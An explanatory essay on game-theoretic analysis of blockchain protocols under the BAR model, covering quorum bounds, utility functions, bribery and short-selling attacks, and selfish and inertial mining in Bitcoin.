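# Rational, altruistic and Byzantine participants in the analysis of blockchain protocols

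## Blockchain protocols and three kinds of participant

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. Each computer holds its own copy, and all of them are supposed to run the same program, called the protocol, which keeps the copies in agreement about who owns what. The parties who run these computers are called participants. Nobody can stop a participant from running a modified program instead. Every proof that a blockchain is secure therefore relies on an assumption about how participants behave, and it guarantees security only if that assumption is true.

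Analysts make different assumptions about how participants behave. Computer scientists who study faults divide participants into those that work correctly and those that might do anything. Game theorists assume that everyone pursues their own gain. The BAR model, which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin introduced in 2005, combines the two approaches. BAR stands for the three types of participant the model allows: Byzantine, altruistic and rational.

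### How participants keep a shared ledger

Participants group transactions into ordered batches called blocks and add the blocks one after another to a chain. The lecture notes *Consensus Basics* start with nearly the simplest possible scheme, in which participants take turns, one per second, and whoever has the turn sends a block to all the others, who append it. This works until a participant's machine crashes during its turn or the network delays a message. A dishonest participant could also use its turn to send different blocks to different participants.

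The result may be a fork, a split into conflicting ledgers, which makes theft possible. A buyer can pay a merchant on one branch, take the goods, and spend the same coins elsewhere on the other branch. Whichever branch survives, this double spend leaves one of the two recipients unpaid for what they provided.

A good protocol should have two properties. Safety means that participants who follow the protocol never accept conflicting ledgers, though one participant's copy may lag behind another's. Liveness means that valid transactions eventually get into the ledger. Safety alone is trivial to achieve, since participants who never add a block never disagree.

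Turn-taking and voting both require a way to decide who gets a turn or a vote, because one person can create many identities. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which participants called miners compete to solve a computational puzzle. The winner adds the next block and collects a reward, so a miner's influence depends on computing power rather than the number of identities. In *SoK*, a survey of game theory for cryptocurrencies, Azouvi and Hicks (2019) put the price of controlling half of Bitcoin's computing power for one hour at about $670,000 in May 2019. They write that Bitcoin's security requires the miners who control most of this power to follow the rules, "whether because they are honest or simply rational".

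In proof of stake, participants are called validators, and they gain influence by locking up coins as a deposit. In *CoBRA* (Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2025), every validator has a deposit of the same size, so somebody who locks ten deposits can run ten validators. Many proof-of-stake systems work by voting. Validators vote for a block by signing it, and the block becomes final once a fixed number of them, called a quorum, have signed. Together, their signatures form a certificate that anyone can check. Signatures can also prove some misconduct, such as signing two conflicting blocks, and the protocol can then confiscate the validator's deposit, which is called slashing.

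How much misconduct a protocol can survive also depends on the network. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time, usually written Δ. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines a weaker condition, partial synchrony, in which either a bound exists but is unknown, or a known bound holds only after some unknown time. Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains*, recommends partial synchrony as the realistic choice for the Internet, where outages and attacks happen without warning but do end. Protocols designed for partial synchrony usually aim for safety at all times and liveness once the network has settled. In a synchronous network, a participant who hears nothing from another within Δ knows that the other is at fault, but under partial synchrony the message may just be late.

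### Counting votes when some participants are Byzantine

In the classical model, participants are either correct and follow the protocol, or Byzantine and may behave in any way. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) assumes that one adversary can coordinate all the Byzantine machines and slow down the correct ones, but cannot delay them indefinitely or break the cryptography. The classical model does not consider motive. According to *Consensus Basics*, researchers in the 1980s wanted protocols that could survive buggy software, and they designed for arbitrary behaviour because nobody could predict what a buggy machine would do.

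The model needs a limit on the number of Byzantine participants. Let n be the total number of participants and f the largest number of Byzantine participants the protocol is designed to tolerate. Under partial synchrony, n must be at least 3f + 1, and lecture slides from Stanford derive this bound by counting votes. Let q be the size of a quorum.

- For liveness, q can be at most n − f, because the f Byzantine participants may never vote.
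- For safety, any two quorums must have a correct participant in common, since only a correct participant can be relied on not to vote for both of two conflicting blocks. Two quorums of size q share at least 2q − n members, so 2q − n must be at least f + 1.

Putting the largest permitted quorum, q = n − f, into the safety condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, which is n ≥ 3f + 1.

Suppose there are four validators, A, B, C and D, with f = 1 and a quorum of three. If A, B and C sign block X, any quorum for a conflicting block Y must include at least two of them. At most one of those two is Byzantine, and the other refuses to sign Y. If D sends no messages, the other three still form a quorum, so the ledger keeps growing.

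Three validators are too few to tolerate one Byzantine validator under partial synchrony. The quorum has to be two, because otherwise one silent validator could halt the protocol. But then a Byzantine validator C can sign block X with A and block Y with B, so both blocks have valid certificates. If A and B could count on hearing from each other within Δ, they could compare votes before accepting a block and catch C's double signature. Under partial synchrony they have no such guarantee, and they cannot wait for a message that may never have been sent.

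This count covers protocols that use quorums, but Roughgarden gives a proof for every deterministic protocol, again with three participants. Bob, who is Byzantine, runs two copies of the program and tells Alice that his starting value is 1 and Carol that it is 0, while the network delays all messages between Alice and Carol. Alice cannot rule out that Bob is honest and Carol has gone silent, so she must eventually settle on 1. By the same reasoning, Carol settles on 0. Digital signatures do not help, because Bob forges nothing. In a synchronous network, however, Dwork and colleagues note that agreement is possible with signatures no matter how many participants are Byzantine.

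### Games, expected utility and Nash equilibrium

Game theory starts from what participants want. A game has players, a set of strategies for each of them (a strategy is a complete rule for what to do in light of what the player has seen) and a utility function for each, which assigns a number to every outcome. Clement, Li and colleagues, in *BAR Primer*, turn a protocol into a game by treating the prescribed program as one strategy among many, and utility as benefits minus costs. Since a player rarely knows for certain what will happen, it weights the utility u of each outcome o by the probability of that outcome under strategy s, and adds up the results:

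EU(s) = Σ P(o | s) × u(o)

Suppose two participants can each forward a new block to the rest of the network, at a cost of 2. If the block arrives in time, each of them receives 10, whoever did the forwarding. The chance that it arrives is 0.9 if both forward it, 0.75 if one does and 0.6 if neither does. A participant who forwards alongside the other expects 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. One who leaves the work to the other expects 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. The full set of expected utilities for one participant is:

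| | The other forwards | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward** | 7 | 5.5 |
| **Do not forward** | 7.5 | 6 |

Not forwarding is better by half a unit whatever the other participant does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative strategy s′,

EUᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ)

where s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everybody else. Two forwarding participants are not in equilibrium, because either could move from 7 to 7.5. Two participants who do not forward are in equilibrium, although both would be better off at 7 than at 6.

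A designer can shift the equilibrium by changing the payoffs. If the protocol could detect a failure to forward and charge 1 for it, the lower row would fall to 6.5 and 5, and forwarding would be the better choice in both columns. People do not always respond to penalties this way. Azouvi and Hicks recall a nursery that fined parents for collecting their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later, and this continued after the nursery dropped the fine.

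### Altruistic, rational and Byzantine participants

In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) found neither of the older models adequate for systems that many independent owners run together. One such system is their own BAR-B, in which members store backups of one another's files.

The Byzantine model treats every deviation as a fault and requires a bound on the number of faults. But in some systems every participant may benefit from deviating, and Aiyer and colleagues call the bound "not tenable" there. Clement and colleagues add that a few mouse clicks can switch a machine from obedient to selfish, so an analyst who counts selfish participants as Byzantine soon passes the threshold beyond which many problems have no solution.

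In the four-validator example, a single bribe can fork the ledger. Suppose D is Byzantine and C is rational and will accept a large enough bribe. D bribes C, and both sign X and Y. A has seen only X and signs it, while B has seen only Y and signs that. Each block now has three signatures, so the ledger has forked even though only one of the four validators is malicious. *CoBRA*, by Avarikioti and colleagues, likewise states that a single rational validator who takes a bribe from Byzantine ones can be enough to break a traditional protocol. Reclassifying C as Byzantine would put the case outside the theorem and hide the fact that C's behaviour depends on the size of the bribe. If C stands to lose a deposit of 100 coins, and slashing is certain, a bribe of 80 will fail and a bribe of 120 will succeed. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) observes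 that analysts still usually prove quorum protocols secure with the two classical types. It objects that validators take part for profit, so the honest supermajority can disappear without anyone being malicious.

Assuming that everyone is rational has the opposite weakness. According to Aiyer and colleagues, a single broken machine may be enough to disrupt a system designed that way. In the forwarding game, for example, suppose the two participants play once per block, without the fine, and each follows the rule "forward until the other fails to, then never again". Shirking now gains 0.5 once and loses 1 in every later round, so two participants who care enough about the future will both keep forwarding. But if a faulty cable fails to deliver one message, the other participant stops forwarding for good, and both participants' payoffs drop from 7 to 6. An analysis with only rational players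 leaves this case out, because no rational player would have withheld the message.

Aiyer and colleagues therefore allow three types:

- An *altruistic* participant follows the protocol exactly, even when deviating would pay. It corresponds to the "correct" participant of the classical model.
- A *rational* participant maximises its benefit according to a known utility function, and deviates from the protocol if and only if this raises its expected utility. In a tie it follows the protocol, since deviating takes some effort. The function has to cover costs such as computation, bandwidth and the threat of fines, as well as the benefits of taking part.
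- A *Byzantine* participant may deviate in any way and for any reason. Its machine may be broken or in an intruder's hands, or its owner may be maximising some unknown utility function, for instance one that places value on harm to the system.

Whether a participant counts as rational depends on the utility function the analyst assumes. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) notes that altruistic and Byzantine conduct could also come from maximising some utility function, and reserves "rational" for those who maximise their direct payoff from the game. A validator who has bet on a fall in the coin's price may also be trying to maximise its profit, but it is Byzantine if the analyst's function contains only rewards and penalties. Papers also classify collusion differently. Aiyer and colleagues class all colluders as Byzantine, whereas in *CoBRA* rational validators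 may collude with one another and with Byzantine ones.

Of the n participants in a protocol, t are actually Byzantine, k are rational and h are altruistic, so n = t + k + h. The protocol is designed to tolerate f Byzantine participants, but t may exceed f. Aiyer and colleagues assume that t is at most (n − 2)/3, so n must be at least 3f + 2, one more than the classical minimum. They also assume that everyone else is rational, so h is zero. They could defend a limit on t because a trusted authority admitted the members, who might be co-workers or students in one dormitory. An open blockchain has no such authority and has to rely on the cost of computing power or deposits to limit t.

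A model with Byzantine participants must also specify what the rational participants expect from them. In a worst-case equilibrium, rational participants expect the Byzantine ones to do the worst they can. In a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, they expect nothing in particular, and the equilibrium must hold whatever the Byzantine participants do. *Rationality-proof consensus* (2018) argues that blockchains suit this kind of analysis because so much money is at stake. High stakes make it tempting to write a modified program, and they are also a reason to assume as little as possible about the other participants.

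In a 2011 technical report, *Regret-freedom isn't free*, Wong, Levy and colleagues replaced the term "altruistic" with "acquiescent" after learning that readers might confuse two kinds of generosity. An altruistic participant is generous only in that it obeys the protocol at its own expense. A machine that gives away more than the protocol requires, for no identifiable reason, is Byzantine, even if others benefit. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) still uses "altruistic" for validators who follow the protocol whatever bribe they are offered, though many blockchain papers just say "honest".

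## Why analysts assume expected-utility maximisers, and how they write the utility function

Because anyone can join an open blockchain and run a modified program, analysts have to allow for people who do so for money. According to *Rationality-proof consensus*, some Bitcoin miners have skipped checking transactions to spend the time on the mining puzzle, even though this could let invalid transactions into the ledger. The simplest way to model such people is to assume that they modify the program exactly when doing so is profitable.

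Analysts also need a model that helps them set the size of rewards and penalties. Suppose a designer must choose between a deposit of 50 coins and one of 500. An altruistic participant behaves well under either, and a Byzantine one may attack under either, so the designer has grounds for choosing only if some participants weigh gains against losses. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2022), in *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance*, complain that many blockchains added rewards and penalties with little analysis of whether they were large enough. Azouvi and Hicks describe this kind of design as game theory in reverse, in which the designer begins with the outcome, such as a ledger without double spends, and looks for incentives that lead selfish players to it.

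Some designers also assume rationality because they hope it will allow a better protocol. In *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, Ford and Böhme (2019) reject the assumption for open blockchains but explain its appeal. A protocol that only has to withstand profitable attacks can be simpler and more efficient, and it might survive even if half or all of its participants are adversaries, whereas classical protocols require that fewer than a third are.

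### What the assumption commits the analyst to

To calculate an expected utility, the analyst needs a payoff and a probability for every outcome. The probabilities are hard to assign because participants rarely know each other's types. In the standard treatment, which Azouvi and Hicks describe, each player holds a probability distribution over the other players' types and updates it as the game goes on. The analyst has to supply that distribution or replace it with a cruder assumption, such as that Byzantine participants act as harmfully as possible.

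The analyst must also decide how participants treat risk. If utility equals money, participants are risk-neutral and accept any gamble with a positive average return. Suppose a participant owns 100 coins and can try an attack that is equally likely to gain it 120 coins or lose it all 100. The average gain is 10 coins, so a risk-neutral participant attacks. If its utility is the square root of its wealth, keeping the coins gives a utility of 10 and the gamble gives an expected utility of about 7.4, so it declines. Ford and Böhme think risk aversion and other frictions are the likely reason large blockchains rarely suffer attacks that look profitable on paper.

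### Choosing the terms

Running costs are easy to leave out of a utility function, but they can change the result. Karakostas and colleagues call a protocol compliant if no series of individually profitable changes of strategy, starting with everyone following the protocol, leads to a listed infraction such as abstaining or producing conflicting blocks. They find that proof-of-stake protocols whose rewards depend only on a participant's stake can be compliant when costs are negligible and fail when costs are significant, because participants who abstain get the same reward and save on electricity.

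Penalties can also hurt obedient participants. Karakostas and colleagues give the example of an operator who keeps a backup machine to be more reliable. If both machines run at the same time, they may sign conflicting blocks, and the protocol then slashes the operator. Such operators may give up their backups or choose not to take part.

*Rationality-proof consensus* counts as benefits a participant's coin balance and three powers over the ledger: keeping out particular transactions, forcing in its own, and including ones that the rules would reject. According to the paper, a longer list of benefits fits more real people, but it makes the rational participant craftier and the proof longer. People whose motives are not on the list count towards the f Byzantine participants that the protocol can tolerate. Even when mining income is the only benefit listed, a miner who wants the largest share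 of blocks may act differently from one who wants the largest number.

Some of these benefits appear in the analysis only if the time horizon is long enough. Suppose ten validators with equal deposits share 110 coins of rewards a month. Each gets 11, and an eleventh validator would cut that to 10, so the ten gain by leaving the newcomer's deposit transaction out of their blocks. *Rationality-proof consensus* calls this a gatekeeping attack. An analyst who counts only the income from the current block will miss it, because the loss from admitting a newcomer comes later.

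Analysts usually assume that a participant follows the protocol when deviating would give it the same utility. Karakostas and colleagues instead set a threshold, ε, and let a participant switch strategies only if it gains more than ε. If ε is zero, participants will modify their software to gain even a cent, but a high enough ε makes any protocol look stable. The effort of writing a modified program is a reasonable guide to ε until somebody publishes the program and everyone else can copy it.

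That leaves the token price and payoffs from outside the protocol, such as bribes and bets. Leaving out something that deters attackers is fairly safe, since a protocol that resists attack without it should also resist attack with it, but omitting an incentive to attack can make an insecure protocol look secure.

### Two utility functions compared

In *CoBRA*, Avarikioti and colleagues define utility as monetary profit and make four assumptions about rational validators:

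- Running a validator costs next to nothing, so any positive reward is enough to make it take part.
- Voting for somebody else's block also costs next to nothing.
- A validator deviates only if it gains strictly more by doing so.
- A validator counts only payoffs that the ledger itself guarantees, and ignores promises that nothing enforces.

The fourth assumption still allows bribes. A briber can hand over a payment it has already signed. It can also set up a smart contract, a program that runs on the ledger, to pay validators as long as a victim's balance stays the same, which rewards them for excluding the victim's transactions. But Avarikioti and colleagues class a validator as Byzantine if an arrangement outside the ledger sways it.

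For a validator who joins one coalition to fork the ledger, their function comes to

u = g × C / r − D

where g is the number of forks the coalition can create, C is the most that the protocol lets participants spend on each fork, r is the number of rational validators sharing the proceeds, and D is the deposit. A validator who does not fork gets u = R + B, where R is its participation rewards and B is any bribe for refusing to sign particular blocks.

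Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh (2026), in *WIP: SNARE*, write a different function for a protocol called SNARE, which pays members of a coalition to betray it:

u = A + (b − 1) × G / r + W − L

Here A is 1 if the participants agree on a single valid result and 0 otherwise. If the ledger splits into b branches, the r rational members of the coalition share loot of G for each branch beyond the first. W is the reward for the participant the protocol selects as winner, and L is the deposit of a participant the protocol slashes. Each term is zero for any participant it does not apply to.

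| | CoBRA | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| **A working ledger** | Valued only through participation rewards | Worth 1 in itself |
| **Loot** | Shared equally among rational members | Shared equally among rational members |
| **Bribes** | Included if the ledger guarantees them | No separate term |
| **Rewards** | For taking part | For betraying a coalition |
| **Slashing** | Applies to every validator who forks | Applies to participants whom the protocol slashes |
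| **Token price and outside bets** | Left out | Left out |

The two functions treat loot in the same way. If a coalition with three rational members creates one extra branch worth 300 coins, each of those members gets 100 in both. The functions differ in the reason they give a participant to want the ledger to work. SNARE's agreement term values this directly, so G, W and L have to be in units that make agreement worth 1. In CoBRA, a validator values the ledger only as a source of income.

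I would expect a critic to question CoBRA's assumptions about costs first, given what Karakostas and colleagues found about costs and abstaining.

CoBRA reduces the problem by paying validators according to the blocks they propose, so a validator who proposes nothing earns nothing. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh need no utility function for coalitions of up to about 60% of participants, because they prove that such coalitions cannot produce conflicting decisions, whatever their members want.

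### One double spend, three verdicts

Suppose a participant owns 1,000 coins, each worth $10, and has locked 100 of them as a deposit. It can attempt a double spend that has an 80% chance of success and would bring in goods worth $3,000 if it succeeds. The protocol will slash the deposit whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the coin's price does not change, the expected gain is 0.8 × 3,000 − 1,000 = $1,400, so the participant attacks.

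Now suppose that a successful attack cuts the price from $10 to $7. The participant's other 900 coins lose $2,700 with probability 0.8, and the attack is no longer profitable. It becomes profitable again if the participant also bets on the fall by selling short. To do this, the participant borrows 500 coins for a fee of $100, sells them at $10, and buys them back at $7 to return them.

| Expected gain or loss in dollars | Price constant | Price falls | Price falls, with bet |
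|---|---|---|---|
| **Goods** | +2,400 | +2,400 | +2,400 |
| **Slashed deposit** | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| **Fall in value of 900 coins** | 0 | −2,160 | −2,160 |
| **Short sale of 500 coins** | 0 | 0 | +1,200 |
| **Borrowing fee** | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| **Total** | **+1,400** | **−760** | **+340** |

The survey *SoK: Security Analysis of Blockchain-based Cryptocurrency* (2025) gives a formula for the profit of an attacker that gains only from a fall in price. If the attacker holds A coins and borrows B, and the price falls from i to l, the profit is (i − l)(B − A). The attacker therefore profits only if it borrows more coins than it holds. The participant in the table can profit from a smaller bet because it also keeps what it steals.

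The price fall deters this participant only because the attack cannot succeed without it. If enough others have already taken bribes, the price will fall whether or not one more joins in, so the loss no longer affects its choice. *STAKESURE* (2024) argues that this happens in proof of stake without slashing: if a successful attack wipes out the coin's value, a validator who turns down the bribe loses just as much as one who takes it. Slashing changes the choice because it penalises only the attackers. In the model of Ethereum in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023), a participant who joins an attack loses its future payoff whether or not the attack succeeds, while one who refuses keeps it if the attack fails.

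*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) likewise separates attacks that are expensive because the price collapses from those that are expensive because of slashing. It calculates the cost of an attack without counting gains from double spends and short positions, so an analyst still has to compare that cost with what the attacker could gain elsewhere.

Ford and Böhme use the outside bet as a general argument against assuming rationality. Suppose an open system is secure against rational participants but has a weakness that nobody could exploit without losing money inside the system. An outsider with enough funds can buy into the system, bet against its coin on another market, and then exploit the weakness, making more on the bet than they lose inside the system. The attack does not have to work every time, because only the attacker knows that the system has become more likely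 to fail. Ford and Böhme conclude that designers of open systems gain nothing from assuming rationality and should defend against Byzantine behaviour instead.

Ford and Böhme call their argument a rough sketch. It requires that the outsider have funds on the scale of the system's total value and that other traders take the opposite side of the bet. They also exempt closed systems whose members are known and can be sued. In BAR terms, the outsider is Byzantine, so the argument makes a fixed limit on t hard to defend when attacking pays well. It does not follow that the other participants ignore rewards and penalties.

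An attacker may be able to make a profitable bet without breaking the ledger. *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) studies staking pools, which lock up coins for customers and give them tradable tokens in return. An attacker with 20% of the stake can manipulate the choice of block proposers so that a rival pool, also with 20%, gets about 8.3% fewer blocks. The attacker then profits by shorting the rival's token with borrowed money. In simulations, the attack was more likely than not to make money against major pools, and in some cases it returned about 11 times what honest staking would.

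### When breaking cryptography counts as a strategy

Security proofs for signatures and other cryptography allow for a tiny chance that an attacker succeeds by luck. Cryptographers call this chance negligible, and ignore it, if it shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every constant c, where λ is roughly the length of the key. A player who maximises expected utility still takes this chance into account.

Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, illustrate the problem with a guessing game. One player picks a string of λ bits and hides it in a cryptographic commitment. The other wins 1 for guessing the string and loses 1 for a wrong guess. If the commitment hid the string perfectly, the only Nash equilibrium would be for both to choose at random. With a real commitment, the guesser can first test some candidate strings against it. This slightly improves the guesser's chances,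 and the payoffs include no penalty for computing, so guessing at random is no longer the best reply. If the prize is large enough, random play is not even an ε-Nash equilibrium, which allows gains of up to ε from deviating.

The effect can also change what players visibly do. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is normally the best strategy. Psomas and colleagues describe an auctioneer who shuffles the sealed bids to hide who made them and opens only the one that sets the price. Suppose a bidder would earn a huge reward for learning which rival values the item most. It can bid extremely high, so that the opened bid is that rival's, and then try to undo the shuffle. The chance of success is negligible, but if the reward is large enough, the average gain exceeds the cost of overpaying.

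Psomas and colleagues propose a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, which compares the average payoffs that a player would see over a feasible number of plays. Let U be the payoff from following the strategy and U′ the payoff from deviating. In the simplest version, with averages over m plays, the condition is

Pr[average U′ ≥ average U] − Pr[average U ≥ average U′] ≤ ε

One of their examples compares an ordinary strategy that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability and a gamble that pays 2²ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ, where k is the key length. When k is 100, the gamble's expected payoff is about 10³⁰, against 1 for the ordinary strategy. But a player would win the gamble only about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so in any realistic number of plays the ordinary strategy almost certainly has the higher average payoff.

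In games with fixed, bounded payoffs, the new definition agrees with Nash equilibrium. Psomas and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium of a game with perfect cryptography remains a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real cryptography replaces it. An analyst can therefore treat signatures as unforgeable when analysing the game.

The theorem covers cryptography that relies on facts such as the difficulty of a computation, but not protocols that rely on people behaving well, such as blockchains. Psomas and colleagues give the example of a miner who earns more for finishing a task quickly, as measured by the timestamps on blocks. With a perfect ledger, the miner might work slowly because speed costs too much. On some real blockchains, it can work slowly and still collect the higher payment by manipulating the timestamps. The theorem also does not justify ignoring attacks that are merely unlikely,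 because a chance of one in ten thousand that does not shrink as keys get longer is not negligible in this sense.

### Participants who imitate instead of optimising

Zhang and Tian (2022), in *On Blockchain We Cooperate*, doubt that participants work out the best strategy in advance, and model them as copying whatever has paid. In each round, the members of a committee choose between an honest strategy and one that tries to get invalid blocks accepted. They look at past payoffs but do not think ahead. If a share x of them was honest in the last round, and the two strategies had expected payoffs V_H and V_B, the honest share in the next round is

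x × V_H / (x × V_H + (1 − x) × V_B)

For example, if 60% are honest and the payoffs are 3 for honesty and 2 for the alternative, the honest share rises to 1.8/2.6, or about 69%.

The committee can become entirely honest, become entirely dishonest or settle into a stable mixture, depending on its initial share of honest members. If a block needs two thirds of the votes, Zhang and Tian's conditions imply that a committee that starts at least two-thirds honest becomes entirely honest, and one that starts at most one-third honest becomes entirely dishonest. Between these thresholds, neither group can get its blocks accepted, the committee never converges on one strategy, and liveness is not guaranteed.

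Larger rewards help, though perhaps less than a designer would hope. When the voting threshold is low enough for either group to reach it, the honest share generally has to start above

(R − s + p) / (2R − 2s + p)

where R is the reward for voting for an accepted block, s is the cost of sending a vote, and p is what honest participants lose when an invalid block gets through. With R = 10, s = 2 and p = 1, the honest share has to start above 53%. Doubling the reward lowers that only to about 51%.

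Zhang and Tian call the dishonest strategy Byzantine, but their participants adopt it because it is profitable, which puts them closer to the rational type in the BAR model. The participants also have only two strategies to copy, so none of them can be the first to try a short sale or a new kind of bribe. Imitation plausibly explains small decisions that people make thousands of times, such as whether to check a block. For a theft that only has to work once, it is safer to assume that someone has calculated the expected payoff.

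## Analysing a protocol as if everyone were rational: the case of Bitcoin mining

After choosing a utility function, an analyst usually tests a protocol by assuming that everyone follows it and asking whether anyone could gain by deviating. Many people believed that Bitcoin passed this test. Kroll, Davey and Felten argued in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* that it has a Nash equilibrium in which all miners follow the rules, but their analysis left out miners who find a block and keep it secret. Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed in *Majority is not Enough* that hiding blocks can pay, so following the protocol is not always an equilibrium.

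### The mining game

Each miner has a share of the network's computing power, and that share is its chance of finding the next block. It chooses which existing block to build on and when to publish the blocks it finds. Under Bitcoin's rules, a miner should build on the longest chain and publish immediately. If two branches are equally long, it should build on the one it heard of first. Blocks that end up outside the longest chain earn nothing.

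Miners find a block about every ten minutes, and news of it spreads within seconds, so accidental forks are rare. Eyal and Sirer estimate that one occurs about every 60 blocks. A small miner can wait years for a reward, so most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and divide the income.

Eyal and Sirer treat one pool as a single player with a share α of the mining power and assume that everyone else follows the rules. The pool's utility is its share of the blocks in the longest chain.

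### Selfish mining, state by state

In the strategy that Eyal and Sirer call selfish mining, the pool hides its new blocks so that the other miners waste effort on a branch that will lose. Its next move depends on its lead, the number of blocks by which its branch is longer than the public one.

- **No fork.** If the pool finds a block, it hides it and leads by one. If the others find one, everybody builds on it, including the pool.
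- **Lead of one.** If the pool finds another block, it leads by two. If the others find one, the pool publishes its hidden block at once, which creates a tie between two branches.
- **Tie.** The pool builds on its own block. So does a fraction γ of the other miners' power, belonging to those who heard of the pool's block first. If the pool finds the next block, it earns two blocks. If another miner finds it on top of the pool's block, each side earns one. If another miner finds it on the rival branch, the others earn two and the pool loses its block.
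- **Lead of two.** If the others find a block, the pool publishes its two hidden blocks. Its branch is now longer by one, so everyone switches to it and the others' work is wasted.
- **Lead of three or more.** If the others find a block, the pool publishes one of its own and its lead shrinks by one. It can already count that block as income, because it is still far enough ahead to win.

To calculate the pool's income, Eyal and Sirer work out how often each situation occurs. A lead of one is α times as common as no fork, and each longer lead is α/(1 − α) times as common as the lead one block shorter. The table applies their equations to a pool with 40% of the power that loses every tie it does not break itself (γ = 0).

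| Situation when a block is found | Occurrences per 1,000 blocks found | Blocks the pool earns | Blocks the others earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fork** | 410 | 0 | 246 |
| **Lead of one** | 164 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tie** | 98 | 79 | 118 |
| **Lead of two** | 109 | 131 | 0 |
| **Lead of three or more** | 219 | 131 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **341** | **364** |

If the pool had followed the rules, it would have earned 400 blocks and the others 600. Selfish mining costs the pool 59 blocks and the others 236, so the pool's share of the chain rises to 341/705, or about 48%. The general formula is

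R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

A simulation with 1,000 miners gave results that matched it.

### How large the pool has to be

Selfish mining raises the pool's share when R is greater than α. For pools with less than half the power, this happens when

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ)

With γ = 0, the pool needs more than a third of the mining power to gain. With γ = 1/2, it needs more than a quarter. With γ = 1, a pool of any size gains because it never loses a tie.

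A pool can increase γ by adding many machines that do no mining but pass on its blocks quickly and ignore competing ones. Eyal and Sirer therefore thought the real threshold might be close to zero. They proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which fixes γ at 1/2 and the threshold at 1/4.

They also expected a successful pool to grow. In the example, each member earns about 1.21 times its fair share, while miners outside the pool earn about 0.86 times theirs. Outsiders therefore want to join, and members want to admit them because income per member rises with the pool's size. Once the pool has a majority, it can ignore everyone else's blocks and take all the rewards.

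### Number of blocks or share of blocks

The pool in the example increases its share of the blocks but earns fewer of them, 341 instead of 400. Whether selfish mining benefits the pool therefore depends on whether it wants a larger share or more blocks.

Bitcoin resets the difficulty of its puzzle every 2,016 blocks to keep the average at one block every ten minutes. Until the next reset, the wasted blocks slow the chain down and the pool loses income. After the reset, the chain grows at its normal speed, and the pool collects 48% of the blocks instead of 40%. If the pool starts just after a reset and total mining power stays constant, it falls behind for about 20 days and makes up the loss in the next 14.

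Kiayias and Stouka (2020), in *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, use this distinction to explain why earlier papers disagreed about Bitcoin. They call the payoffs virtual because they exist only as entries in the ledger. A miner gains nothing from a reward that appears in its own copy if the other copies do not show it. Kiayias and Stouka therefore measure a coalition's utility according to the copies that outsiders hold, and compare a run in which the coalition follows the protocol with one in which it deviates. The protocol is an equilibrium if, with all but negligible probability,

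U_max(deviate) ≤ U_min(follow) + ε × |U_min(follow)| + ε′

U_max is the coalition's utility calculated from whichever outsider's copy is most favourable to it, U_min is its utility calculated from the least favourable copy, and ε and ε′ are small tolerances. The condition applies to the utility the coalition actually gets, because an average could hide a real chance of a large gain.

| What the coalition wants | Fixed difficulty | Adjusting difficulty |
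|---|---|---|
| **Number of blocks** | Equilibrium, even against n − 1 participants | Not an equilibrium |
| **Number of blocks, minus mining costs** | The same, if costs are low enough | Not an equilibrium |
| **Share of blocks** | Not an equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

With fixed difficulty, the number of blocks a coalition finds depends only on its computing power. Hiding blocks can only make them more likely to end up outside the chain. Even a coalition of all participants but one cannot find more blocks by excluding the last participant, although it can increase its share of the blocks in the chain.

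The results for share of blocks assume that the coalition can always deliver its blocks first (γ = 1). Each of its blocks can then displace one of the other miners' blocks, so a coalition with 20% of the power can get about 20/80, or 25%, of the chain. Kiayias and Stouka also analyse Fruitchain, a redesigned protocol that pays miners for smaller units called fruits. Following it remains an equilibrium for miners who want a larger share, as long as the coalition has less than half the power.

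Share of blocks is the better measure of a long-lived Bitcoin miner's payoff, because the miner's income depends on that share once the difficulty adjusts. But a miner that rents equipment for a week may stop before the next adjustment, so this reasoning may not apply to it.

### A mining rule that is an equilibrium

Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026) proved in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* that a mining rule can give each miner a share of blocks equal to its share of mining power and also be an equilibrium, provided that every miner has less than half the power.

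The inertial mining rule changes only how miners respond to forks. A miner stays on its current branch unless a rival branch is at least I blocks longer. If everyone follows the rule, no forks occur and the ledger is the same as under Bitcoin's rules.

Suppose I is 6, and a selfish pool reveals two hidden blocks after the others have found one. Everyone would switch to the longer branch under Bitcoin's rules, but under inertial mining the others stay on their own branch unless the pool extends its lead from one block to six. A pool with 40% of the mining power has about a 13% chance of ever doing so.

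Ruling out every other way of deviating was harder. The proof gives each new block a score, which is 1 − α if the block belongs to the deviating miner and stays in the chain, plus α for every block of other miners that it displaces. These weights reflect how much each event raises the miner's share. If the miner follows the rules, it finds the next block with probability α, so the expected score is α(1 − α). Mueller-Frank and colleagues show that when I is large enough, no strategy has a higher long-run average score.

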